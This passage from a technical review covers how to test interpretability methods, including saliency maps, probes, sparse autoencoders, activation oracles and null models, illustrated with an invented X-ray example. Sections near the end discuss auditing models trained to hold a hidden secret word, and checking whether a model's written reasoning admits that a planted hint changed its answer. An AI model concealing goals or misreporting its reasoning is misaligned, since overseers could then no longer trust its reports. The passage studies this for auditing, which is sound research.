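A more direct approach is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes to detect whether a model responds to small changes in one feature. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ times the change in the input, and the developer wants to detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random changes, there are no false alarms and the probability of detection is at least

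$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough for a probability above 90 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, and the paper's estimate for a ten-pixel watermark is about 20,000. Deleting the whole watermark takes only one run per picture, but is a simpler test of whether the watermark's presence matters. Both methods require the developer to know which pixels to change.

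### Evidence that explanations can find faults

Explanations have still helped researchers find real defects. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge several such studies. One is a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues of "Clever Hans" predictors, models that reach right answers for the wrong reasons. In another, from 2020, DeGrave and colleagues found that systems for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs had learned shortcuts. In text, Han and colleagues used influence functions in 2020 to show that a language model depended on quirks of its dataset.

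Cases like the radiographs are valuable because the fault wasn't planted, which addresses the complaint that experimenters test only artificial defects. But they can't show how reliable the methods are. Researchers are more likely to publish a map that helped them find a shortcut than one that didn't, and we can't tell from published successes how often the same methods would have pointed to a shortcut in a sound model.

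He, Chen and colleagues (2023) also reported favourable results with a planted defect in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They pasted aeroplanes onto coasts and cats into bedrooms, and trained a network to tell the two classes apart. It classified backgrounds without objects with 90.1 per cent accuracy, but objects without backgrounds with only 58.45 per cent. They then compared explanations with a mask that marked the background. Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared, which combines Integrated Gradients with averaging over noisy copies and then squares the scores, had an SSIM of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for Integrated Gradients alone.

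The study's main purpose was to test ways of choosing an explanation method. In one test, the team gradually trained a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small white square appeared, and checked whether the maps covered more of the square as the network learned to respond to it. When the team ran tests of this kind on the network with planted backgrounds, Integrated SmoothGrad-Squared scored better than Integrated Gradients, as it did when the maps were compared with the mask.

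This is encouraging, but it comes from one network with a visible fault that the experimenters knew about. The mask also may not have been a fair standard. When the team put cats on coasts and aeroplanes in bedrooms, the network followed the background in about 65 per cent of the pictures, so the object must have decided many of the others. In the example that He and colleagues show, Integrated Gradients marked both the sky and the aeroplane, which could be accurate if the network uses both.

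The ranking also conflicts with the 2020 results on birds and dogs, in which Integrated Gradients had an SSIM of 0.70 with the strict background mask and SmoothGrad Squared, a close relative of the method He's team favoured, had 0.063. Squaring scores between 0 and 1 makes the small ones much smaller, which darkens most of the map. The result may therefore depend on how each team scaled its maps before comparing them, so neither figure is a good basis for choosing a method.

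Bastings and colleagues ran a similar experiment on text classifiers in 2021 and found, according to Adebayo and colleagues, that an explanation method's effectiveness depended on the task, the spurious signal and other properties of the dataset.

### From a suspicion to a confirmed fault

Adebayo and colleagues advise a developer who already suspects a visible signal to compute attributions on pictures that contain it, for the class associated with the signal in training. With TCAV, they recommend testing the signal as a concept against that class. With influence functions, they recommend starting from a test picture that contains the signal.

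But a developer who can follow this advice may not need an explanation method. If she suspects that the model relies on the tag and has pictures with and without it, she can add the tag to other pictures and count how often the answer changes. This is the spurious score, which the researchers used to decide which models were defective. It works for blur as well as for tags, and a tag that is visible but that the model doesn't use won't raise it.

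Explanations would be most useful earlier, in giving the developer the idea. The experiments support this use less, but the measure for unknown signals may be too pessimistic, because it covers only the case where she sees no pictures with the signal. A model can learn to rely on a tag only if its training pictures contain tags, so a developer who looked through maps of training pictures from every class would see some with tags. She might then notice a bright spot in the corner even if she had never thought of tags.

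Some bright spots would be false alarms, since sound models' maps often resemble the mask too. She can check for this by editing the pictures. If she covers the tags and the model's answers stay the same, the bright spot was probably a false alarm. However, a model like $f_{\text{either}}$ would also pass this check on pictures that show real disease, so she should also add the tag to pictures of healthy patients. Blur is harder to catch at this stage, because no bright spot on an attribution map would suggest the right edit.

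## Explanations of language models

Saliency methods compute a map directly from a model, but most methods for explaining language models must first be trained. They learn from examples how to interpret the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). A good result can therefore come from the language model, from the text it is processing, or from the explanation method's own training. These sources are easy to confuse, and researchers have developed different tests for each.

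### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a language model's activations. The researcher trains the probe and leaves the language model unchanged. A linear probe for parts of speech takes the vector of activations $h$ for one word and returns

$$\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training sets the numbers in $A$ and $b$, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into a probability for each part of speech. An accurate probe does not by itself show that the language model represents parts of speech, because the activations might only identify the word, and the probe might have learned from its own training that "dog" is usually a noun.

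Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 tags used in the real task. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows three probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

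| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes performed about equally well on the real task. But the larger network also memorized most of the random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

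The control works only because each word has the same random tag every time it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes control tasks more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs. If every occurrence of a word got a new random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new text, so even a probe that had memorized the vocabulary would look selective.

Selectivity also depends on the activations. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer.

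*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection by questioning the assumption that a control task measures the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested otherwise. The activations do not contain the random tags, but they do contain the identities of the words, and the easier they make it to identify the words, the easier the tags are to memorize. Selectivity is therefore a safer guide when comparing probes on the same activations than when comparing layers or models.

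A control task also has to match the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of thought would succeed when patched, or copied, into another run. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other pattern. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had evidently learned more than position. The average gain in AUC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

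### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Suppose a model for screening job applications computes two numbers, $u$ for the applicant's experience and $v$ for the applicant's sex, and its later layers return $u$. The model may compute $v$ only because the application mentions the applicant's sex. A probe can read the applicant's sex from $v$ with perfect accuracy, but changing $v$ never changes the model's answer. A developer who took the probe's accuracy as evidence of discrimination would be mistaken.

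The developer can test whether the model uses $v$ by changing its value and running the remaining layers. This check is like adding a hospital tag to an X-ray, except that the edit is inside the network. It shares a weakness with interventional Shapley values, because the edited activations may be a combination that no real text would produce.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property that somebody trained it to find. Single neurons are not much help in finding others, because a neuron in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to split the activations into cleaner parts. It approximates a vector of activations $x$ as a weighted sum of directions:

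$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction fixed by training, and $z_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active on the current token. One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the activities $z$ from $x$, and the other part, the decoder, contains the directions. There can be over 70,000 features for about 2,000 activations, but nearly all of them are inactive on any one token. A common training objective is to minimize

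$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

which is the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total activity. Other versions simply keep the most active features and set the rest to zero.

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to specify concepts beforehand. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) consider this the method's main strength. Researchers find out afterwards what a feature stands for, usually by asking another language model to describe the texts on which the feature is most active. An automated interpretability score then measures how well a language model can use the description to predict where else the feature is active.

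### Autoencoders for random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on what the language model has learned. As in the parameter randomization test for saliency maps, they randomized the model. They took Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained sparse autoencoders in the normal way on the random models' activations. In other versions, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) or used Pythia's weights from before training.

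For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features and used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens activated them. On the largest model in the study, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the team gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the same token no longer had a consistent representation.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because the text already has the right structure. Suppose the input vectors are sparse combinations of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

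$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse activities $z$ stay the same, so an autoencoder could recover the same features from the random network's activations. Heap's group saw similar behaviour in small random networks with ReLUs, but they leave open whether this is the main reason for their results.

However, most features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, while features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that is active only on the word "file" is among the easiest to describe, so a set of such features can score as well as a set of abstract ones.

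As Heap and colleagues emphasize, the study therefore shows that the average score is flawed, not that autoencoders find the same things in trained and random models. The overlap was also smaller for small models. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which the scores did separate trained from random one-layer models.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

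All four autoencoder architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations when some features were much more common than others, as in real text. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. When the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions and the others recovered almost none.

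The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real ones, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. The bias towards common features is still worrying for debugging, because an unsuspected defect may depend on something rare. Rare features can also be unstable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that rare features in a wide autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, stayed active on a paraphrase only 58.5 per cent of the time.

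For real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov's group compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions $d_j$ stayed at random values while the encoder learned when to activate each one.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a feature is active stayed random, while its threshold and direction were free to change.
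- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The team used several standard tests. Sparse probing measures how well the single most informative feature predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether changing feature values can alter one fact without affecting others. For example, the experimenter transfers some of the feature values for "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French.

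The baselines scored close to the trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but these scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing and 0.66 on sparse probing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $f$ any direction perpendicular to it. Training can move the feature to

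$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which satisfies the limit but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues describe the changes that this baseline allows as vanishingly small, but they leave room for a good deal of learning. The next table shows what happened as they tightened the limit. The second column gives the highest similarity that a feature could reach with a direction perpendicular to its start.

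| Required similarity to random start | Possible similarity to a new direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Causal editing improved substantially once the decoder's directions could move at all, so results on this test depend on what the decoder learns. Sparse probing barely changed until the team removed the limit on their movement. Korznikov's group attributes the high probing scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

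In significance tests across models and layers, fully trained autoencoders beat the frozen versions on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. The baselines therefore do not fully match trained autoencoders, but many of the gaps are small enough that a good score alone is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

Control tasks and the two studies of autoencoders all use randomness, but they answer different questions:

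| Test | What is random | What a high score on the random version suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang's control task | The labels that the probe learns | The probe can succeed by memorizing |
| Heap's random transformers | The language model's weights | The score doesn't require anything the language model learned |
| Korznikov's frozen autoencoders | Part of the autoencoder | The score doesn't require that part to learn anything |

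Only Heap's experiment tests model dependence. A frozen autoencoder still receives the trained model's activations, so its output can change when the model changes, even if its directions are meaningless.

### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

According to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted Heap's results as valid but attributed them partly to the procedure for describing features. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes a similar point about scores based on such descriptions, which mix the quality of the description with the interpretability of the feature. In defending the features, these researchers also concede that the score is not a good reason to trust them.

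Other standard scores have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one feature, he calculated that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Korznikov's group averaged three seeds, which lowers this threshold. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of 5 was much more stable.

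Spurious correlation removal, the test closest to debugging, did badly. The experimenter trains a probe on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male, then switches off the autoencoder features most associated with the bias and measures how much of it disappears. When Chanin switched off 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoder trained, although training should raise it. With the standard setting of ten features, the score still fell for two of the four autoencoders.

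Peng and colleagues defend autoencoders more broadly, noting that the best-known negative results come from tasks where the user already knows the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, on 113 such tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model worked better than changing a feature for making it talk about a chosen concept. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* disputes this result. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are more useful when the concept is unknown, because they can list candidates.

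This argument is a good answer to the results on known concepts, but how well it answers the random baselines depends on the task. One of Peng's examples is finding which concepts predict whether people will click on a news headline. That question is about data, so it does not matter if the features come mostly from the text and would also appear in a random model. Another example is finding which concepts a language model represents when it adds two numbers. The answer to that question has to depend on the trained model.

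Peng's group also propose using autoencoders to find spurious correlations in existing models. A feature that came only from the text could still prompt a developer to check for hospital tags, but she would have to change the tag or the feature to find out whether the model uses it.

### Explanations in words

Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions. One language model turns a vector of activations $h$ into a description $z$, and another, $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training reduces

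$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarizes work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The descriptions in that work were readable and informative, but they also contained false claims about the text the model had been given, and further training didn't reduce the rate of such claims.

The training objective helps explain this, because it rewards descriptions that help rebuild the vector, whether or not they are true. Suppose the first model describes every legal contract as "a letter from Paris", and the second has learned to turn that phrase into the activations for a contract. The reconstruction error could be zero even though the description is always wrong.

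A true description of a model's activations may still contain no information about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) distinguishes privileged information, which is about the model under study, from information already in the input. The study found that activations contain enough information to recover the prompt, so a second model that describes them could reconstruct the prompt and answer from that. The second model could also add its own general knowledge. For example, if the prompt mentions Paris, the description may mention France only because the second model knows that Paris is in France.

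If a describer answers using only the recovered prompt, it will give the same answer for a sound model and a defective one, so it is no more useful for finding the defect than an edge map. According to the 2025 study, tasks are unsuitable for testing these methods if the activations still contain the relevant input.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, likewise report that oracles are hard to evaluate because they can recover the text, and that they give vague or invented answers. Changing the training data and giving the oracles activations from more layers made them much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

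### Hidden words and planted hints

One way around the problem is to ask about something that is in the model's weights but not in its input. The secret-word task, a small version of an audit for hidden behaviour, does this. Experimenters train a model to encode a word without outputting it, and an oracle has to recover the word from the model's activations.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this task to study when an auditor should believe an oracle. They compared five ways of estimating confidence for four oracles, using 6,000 samples for each combination. The oracles were built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. If the auditor could list the possible words, the best-calibrated method was to have the oracle score each one. Otherwise, the best method was to sample twenty free answers and measure how often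 they agreed, after tuning on five secret words the auditor already knew.

An auditor looking for an unknown defect usually has no list of possible answers, and may find it hard to collect five known defects of the same kind. An oracle can also repeat the same wrong answer twenty times, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Tuning on known cases shows how often this happens with secret words, but the rate could be quite different for a hidden goal or a bias.

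A model's outputs can contain clues to a word that never appears in them. To find out what an oracle adds, experimenters therefore need a comparison group of auditors who see only the outputs, like the participants in the dog-breed study who saw only predictions. CHIVE, a benchmark described in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), applies this idea to natural language autoencoders and other tools. It measures whether a tool improves predictions of how a model would behave under changed conditions, compared with predictions from the original text alone.

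Many language models also write out their reasoning before answering. To test whether this reasoning is a reliable explanation, a developer can ask a question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the answer changes to B, she checks whether the written reasoning mentions the note.

The result needs a baseline because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Suppose the model answers B in 10 per cent of runs without the hint and 50 per cent with it. About a fifth of the B answers with the hint would probably have been B without it, so accurate reasoning might not mention the hint in those cases. The developer also needs to look at questions where the hint made no difference, because a model that cited every hint as a reason for its answer would get a perfect score on the questions where the hint mattered. Such a model would be like an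 edge detector, which marks a hospital tag whether or not the classifier uses it.

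## How to judge a method for a given task

A language model that mentions a hint gives a developer evidence only if she knows how often it would mention hints that made no difference. Saliency maps, concept scores and training-example rankings need the same kind of comparison. A developer can test any of them for a particular task in seven steps:

1. Write down the two conditions that the explanation has to tell apart.
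2. Decide what differs between them (learned parameters, labels or single examples) and keep everything else fixed.
3. Reject methods whose output can't change with that difference.
4. Build matched pairs with a planted defect, and confirm the defect from the models' behaviour.
5. Measure detections and false alarms together, on inputs with and without the cue.
6. Compare the results with cheap baselines.
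7. Test the method on people who don't know what the defect is.

Suppose a developer has a classifier that labels knee X-rays "arthritis" or "healthy". Some X-rays have a hospital tag in one corner, and she suspects the classifier relies on it. She wants to know whether gradient maps would reveal this. The numbers in this example are invented.

### Defining the comparison

Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, and to say what they would expect to see if it were false. Their example of a claim too vague for any result to contradict is that neurons tuned to particular features are "the foundation" of how a network functions. Their improved version predicts that disabling neurons tuned to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that accuracy will fall further when the disabled neurons are more sharply tuned. It also predicts what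 should happen if the network spreads the feature over many neurons instead.

The claim "gradient maps explain the classifier" is similarly vague. The developer could instead predict that, on the same tagged X-rays, maps for classifiers that rely on the tag will have a larger share of their total score on the tag than maps for classifiers that don't. If the maps only mark edges, the shares will be equal.

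The two classifiers should differ only in their learned parameters, and only because one learned to use the tag. She therefore keeps the architecture, the X-rays, the training procedure and the random starting parameters the same within each pair. She also fixes the explanation method's settings, including how it scales the maps.

An edge detector fails the third step because it doesn't use the model's parameters. Guided Backpropagation is a doubtful choice if only the upper layers have been retrained, because those layers barely affect its maps. Gradient maps depend on the parameters, so they pass to the next step.

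### Building the pairs

The developer takes 10,000 X-rays without tags, half of them showing arthritis, and pastes a tag onto 2,000. For the defective model, all the tags go on arthritis X-rays. For the sound model, 1,000 go on arthritis X-rays and 1,000 on healthy ones. Both models are trained on the same number of tagged X-rays, so the tag isn't new to either.

She trains six pairs of models, each pair from a different random seed, then adds tags to healthy X-rays and counts how many answers switch to "arthritis". She also removes tags from arthritis X-rays, in case a model uses the tag only when there is also a sign of disease. She discards one pair because the model meant to be defective switches on only 38 per cent of the healthy X-rays. She does this before computing any maps, so that she isn't tempted to discard pairs that make the method look bad. In the remaining five pairs, the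 defective models switch on at least 88 per cent and the sound models on at most 5 per cent.

### Measuring detections and false alarms

The developer now computes the share of each map's total absolute score that falls on the tag. For X-rays without a tag, she uses the same corner of the picture. The table shows the averages over her test X-rays.

| Pair | Tag present: defective | Tag present: sound | No tag: defective | No tag: sound |
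|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

When the tag is present, the defective model has the higher share in all five pairs. A sign test gives the probability of this happening by chance. If the maps carried no information about the defect, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability of five out of five would be

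$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03$$

If pair 4 had the opposite result, the relevant probability would be that of at least four out of five, which is $(5 + 1)/32 = 6/32$, or about 0.19. A single reversal among five pairs would therefore make the result unconvincing. One reversal among eight pairs would not, since the probability of at least seven out of eight is $9/256$, or about 0.04.

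Testing more X-rays on the same five pairs would make each average more precise, but there would still be only five independent comparisons between a defective model and a sound one.

On X-rays without the tag, the defective model has the higher share in only three of the five pairs, and chance alone would produce three or more such pairs half the time. The maps can therefore help her only if she looks at X-rays with tags.

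The sign test also ignores the size of the differences. In practice she will have one classifier and no matching sound model to compare it with, so she needs a cut-off. Flagging every model with a share of 0.15 or more separates the ten models perfectly, but she chose that cut-off after seeing their results. She therefore trains ten new pairs, and the same cut-off flags seven of the ten defective models and two of the ten sound ones.

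If she thinks that one classifier in ten relies on tags, the probability that a flagged classifier does is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.28$$

A flag is a good reason to edit some X-rays and check the classifier, but not to reject it. Both rates are rough because each comes from only ten models.

### Choosing baselines

An edge detector gives the tag a share of 0.11 for every model, because the tag has sharp edges. The sound models average about 0.10, so a share of this size is no evidence that a classifier relies on the tag. The sound models also show how much the share varies between training seeds. Their shares in the first five pairs range from 0.07 to 0.14, so the gap of 0.01 in pair 4 looks small, although the sign test counts it as a full success.

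Another useful baseline is a null model, a system known to lack the property that the explanation is supposed to reveal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that its authors have since revised, argues that researchers should test all claims about the inner workings of AI systems against null models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

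The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT language model with all its weights set at random. The experiment used 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the network's activations over each sentence. Several patterns in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive ($p < 0.05$). A simple probe also predicted the sentiment with some success.

The correlations are easy to dismiss because testing 200 patterns at that threshold would produce about ten hits by chance. By the paper's own account, the standard correction would remove these correlations. The probe is harder to assess, because a probe can identify words such as "wonderful" even from a random network's activations.

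The paper therefore compares a trained network with many random ones. Let $T$ be the score of interest, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $B$ be the number of null models. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models with a score of at least } T}{B + 1}$$

In a comparison of trained BERT with 100 random versions, probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The comparison shows how much training added. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the vectors that represent the input words and survives random layers.

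The right null model depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the classifier the developer is auditing has a tag share of 0.16. None of 20 random networks reaches this value, because their speckled maps spread the score over the whole picture, so $p = 1/21$, or about 0.05. But two of the 15 sound models she has trained reach it, which gives $p = 3/16$, or about 0.19. The map evidently reflects something the classifier learned, but she still has little evidence that the classifier relies on the tag.

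*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several other null models, such as networks with one block of layers reset, partly trained networks and networks trained on shuffled labels. It also suggests randomly rotating the activations, which mixes the neurons together. Rotation can test claims about single neurons but not a linear probe, because training the probe can undo the rotation.

The paper points out that null models can require little compute, since many need no training and 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05. This is less true for debugging, where the most informative null models are sound networks that need training.

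### What a null model can't settle

The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to go wrong, which the X-ray example can illustrate:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The method does well on five pairs by luck |
| Misspecification | A heat map can't express that a model relies on blur |
| Non-identifiability | The tag and bone spurs always appear together, so the model's answers fit reliance on either |
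| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe finds the tag in the activations, and the developer concludes that the model uses it |

Null models and ordinary statistics help most with estimation error and mismatched claims. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem. In its example, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If one researcher switches off $B$ and another switches off $A$, each finds that the remaining unit reproduces the output on its own, and each could claim to have found the mechanism.

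A different experiment shows that the output depends on both units. With $X = 0$, setting either $A$ or $B$ to 1 changes the output to 1. If $X$ were the hospital tag, a developer who switched off one unit and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the unit had nothing to do with the tag.

To make such choices explicit, the paper treats an explanation $e$ as a simple stand-in for the model, and scores it by how well it predicts the answers to a set of questions:

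$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ weights the questions by how much they matter, and $D$ measures the error. For the X-ray classifier, the questions could be how adding or removing a tag changes the output. If two incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report both or ask further questions that distinguish them.

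The paper also responds to possible objections to this approach. Many improvements in methods so far, such as control tasks for probes, are themselves statistical remedies, which weakens the objection that the field needs better methods rather than statistics. People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, since $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally simple. A purely descriptive use of statistics can't support claims about what a component does, because such claims require interventions.

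Perhaps the most relevant objection for debugging is that an explanation only needs to be useful. The paper argues in response that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no null model. In the dog-breed studies, the sound model was the null model.

The framework isn't meant for studies of what people understand or for exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses. Using explanations to look for unsuspected faults is exploratory, but a method's false-alarm rate is still worth knowing, because a method that suggests a hundred faults for every real one would waste a lot of the developer's time.

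### Testing with people

Studies with people are expensive, so a developer may want to drop unpromising methods first. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) do this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by training a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, on exactly the information a participant would see. If the agent can't learn to answer a participant's question from that information, people probably can't either.

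In one test, the agent had to tell from a set of predictions and explanations whether a model's training data had a particular fault. The team took census data and replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as can happen when someone fills in missing values carelessly. They then trained many models on samples with and without the fault. In another test, the agent had to say whether increasing one feature would increase the model's output.

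The team then gave the same questions to people recruited online, with 20 in each group. Participants practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the agent's results taken from the largest setting tested. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its curves serve as the explanation.

| Explanation | Faulty data: agent | Faulty data: people | Effect of a feature: agent | Effect of a feature: people |
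|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100 | 67.4 | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| GAM | 100 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| None | 67.3 | 40.7 | 60.3 | 48.6 |

SHAP was much better than LIME at revealing the faulty data but much worse at revealing the effect of a feature, so which method is better depends on the task.

The agent identified the most useful explanations for people in both tests, but it greatly overestimated how well people would do with them. A high score is therefore a reason to test a method on people, but it can't replace that test, as Chen and colleagues say. A low score can also mislead if the agent gets too little information. When the agent received SHAP explanations for one person instead of 1,000, its accuracy on the faulty data was only 63.2 per cent.

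The agent also learns from labeled examples of the fault, which makes it more like a participant who has been warned about it. Chen's team describe an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues in which participants explored a model with SHAP and GAM and suggested possible problems themselves. Only 4 of 11 mentioned the missing values, and the study had no comparison group without explanations.

The developer with the X-ray classifier needs such a group. She recruits 80 radiographers, tells none of them about the tag, and asks each to approve or reject one model. The table shows how many rejected the model they reviewed; the numbers are again invented.

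| Shown | Defective model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Predictions and maps | 9 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

With the maps, rejections of the defective model rose from 4 to 9, but rejections of the sound model also rose, from 3 to 7. The maps mostly made people more suspicious of any model, so they fail the last step even though they passed the sign test. If she had tested only the defective model, she would have concluded that the maps worked.

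### Changing the purpose

Suppose a medical researcher has the same X-rays and wants to learn which visible signs go with arthritis. The two conditions are now two versions of the data, such as one in which bone spurs go with the diagnosis and one in which they don't. She has to keep the X-rays fixed and change which diagnoses they are paired with. Retraining the model on each version will also change the learned parameters, so she trains several models per version with different random seeds and uses the differences between seeds as a baseline.

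She should still reject an edge detector, but she also has reason to reject gradients and interventional scores. Although both change when the labels change, they can credit a suppressor or miss a sign the model didn't need. The covariance between each sign and the diagnosis is closer to what she wants.

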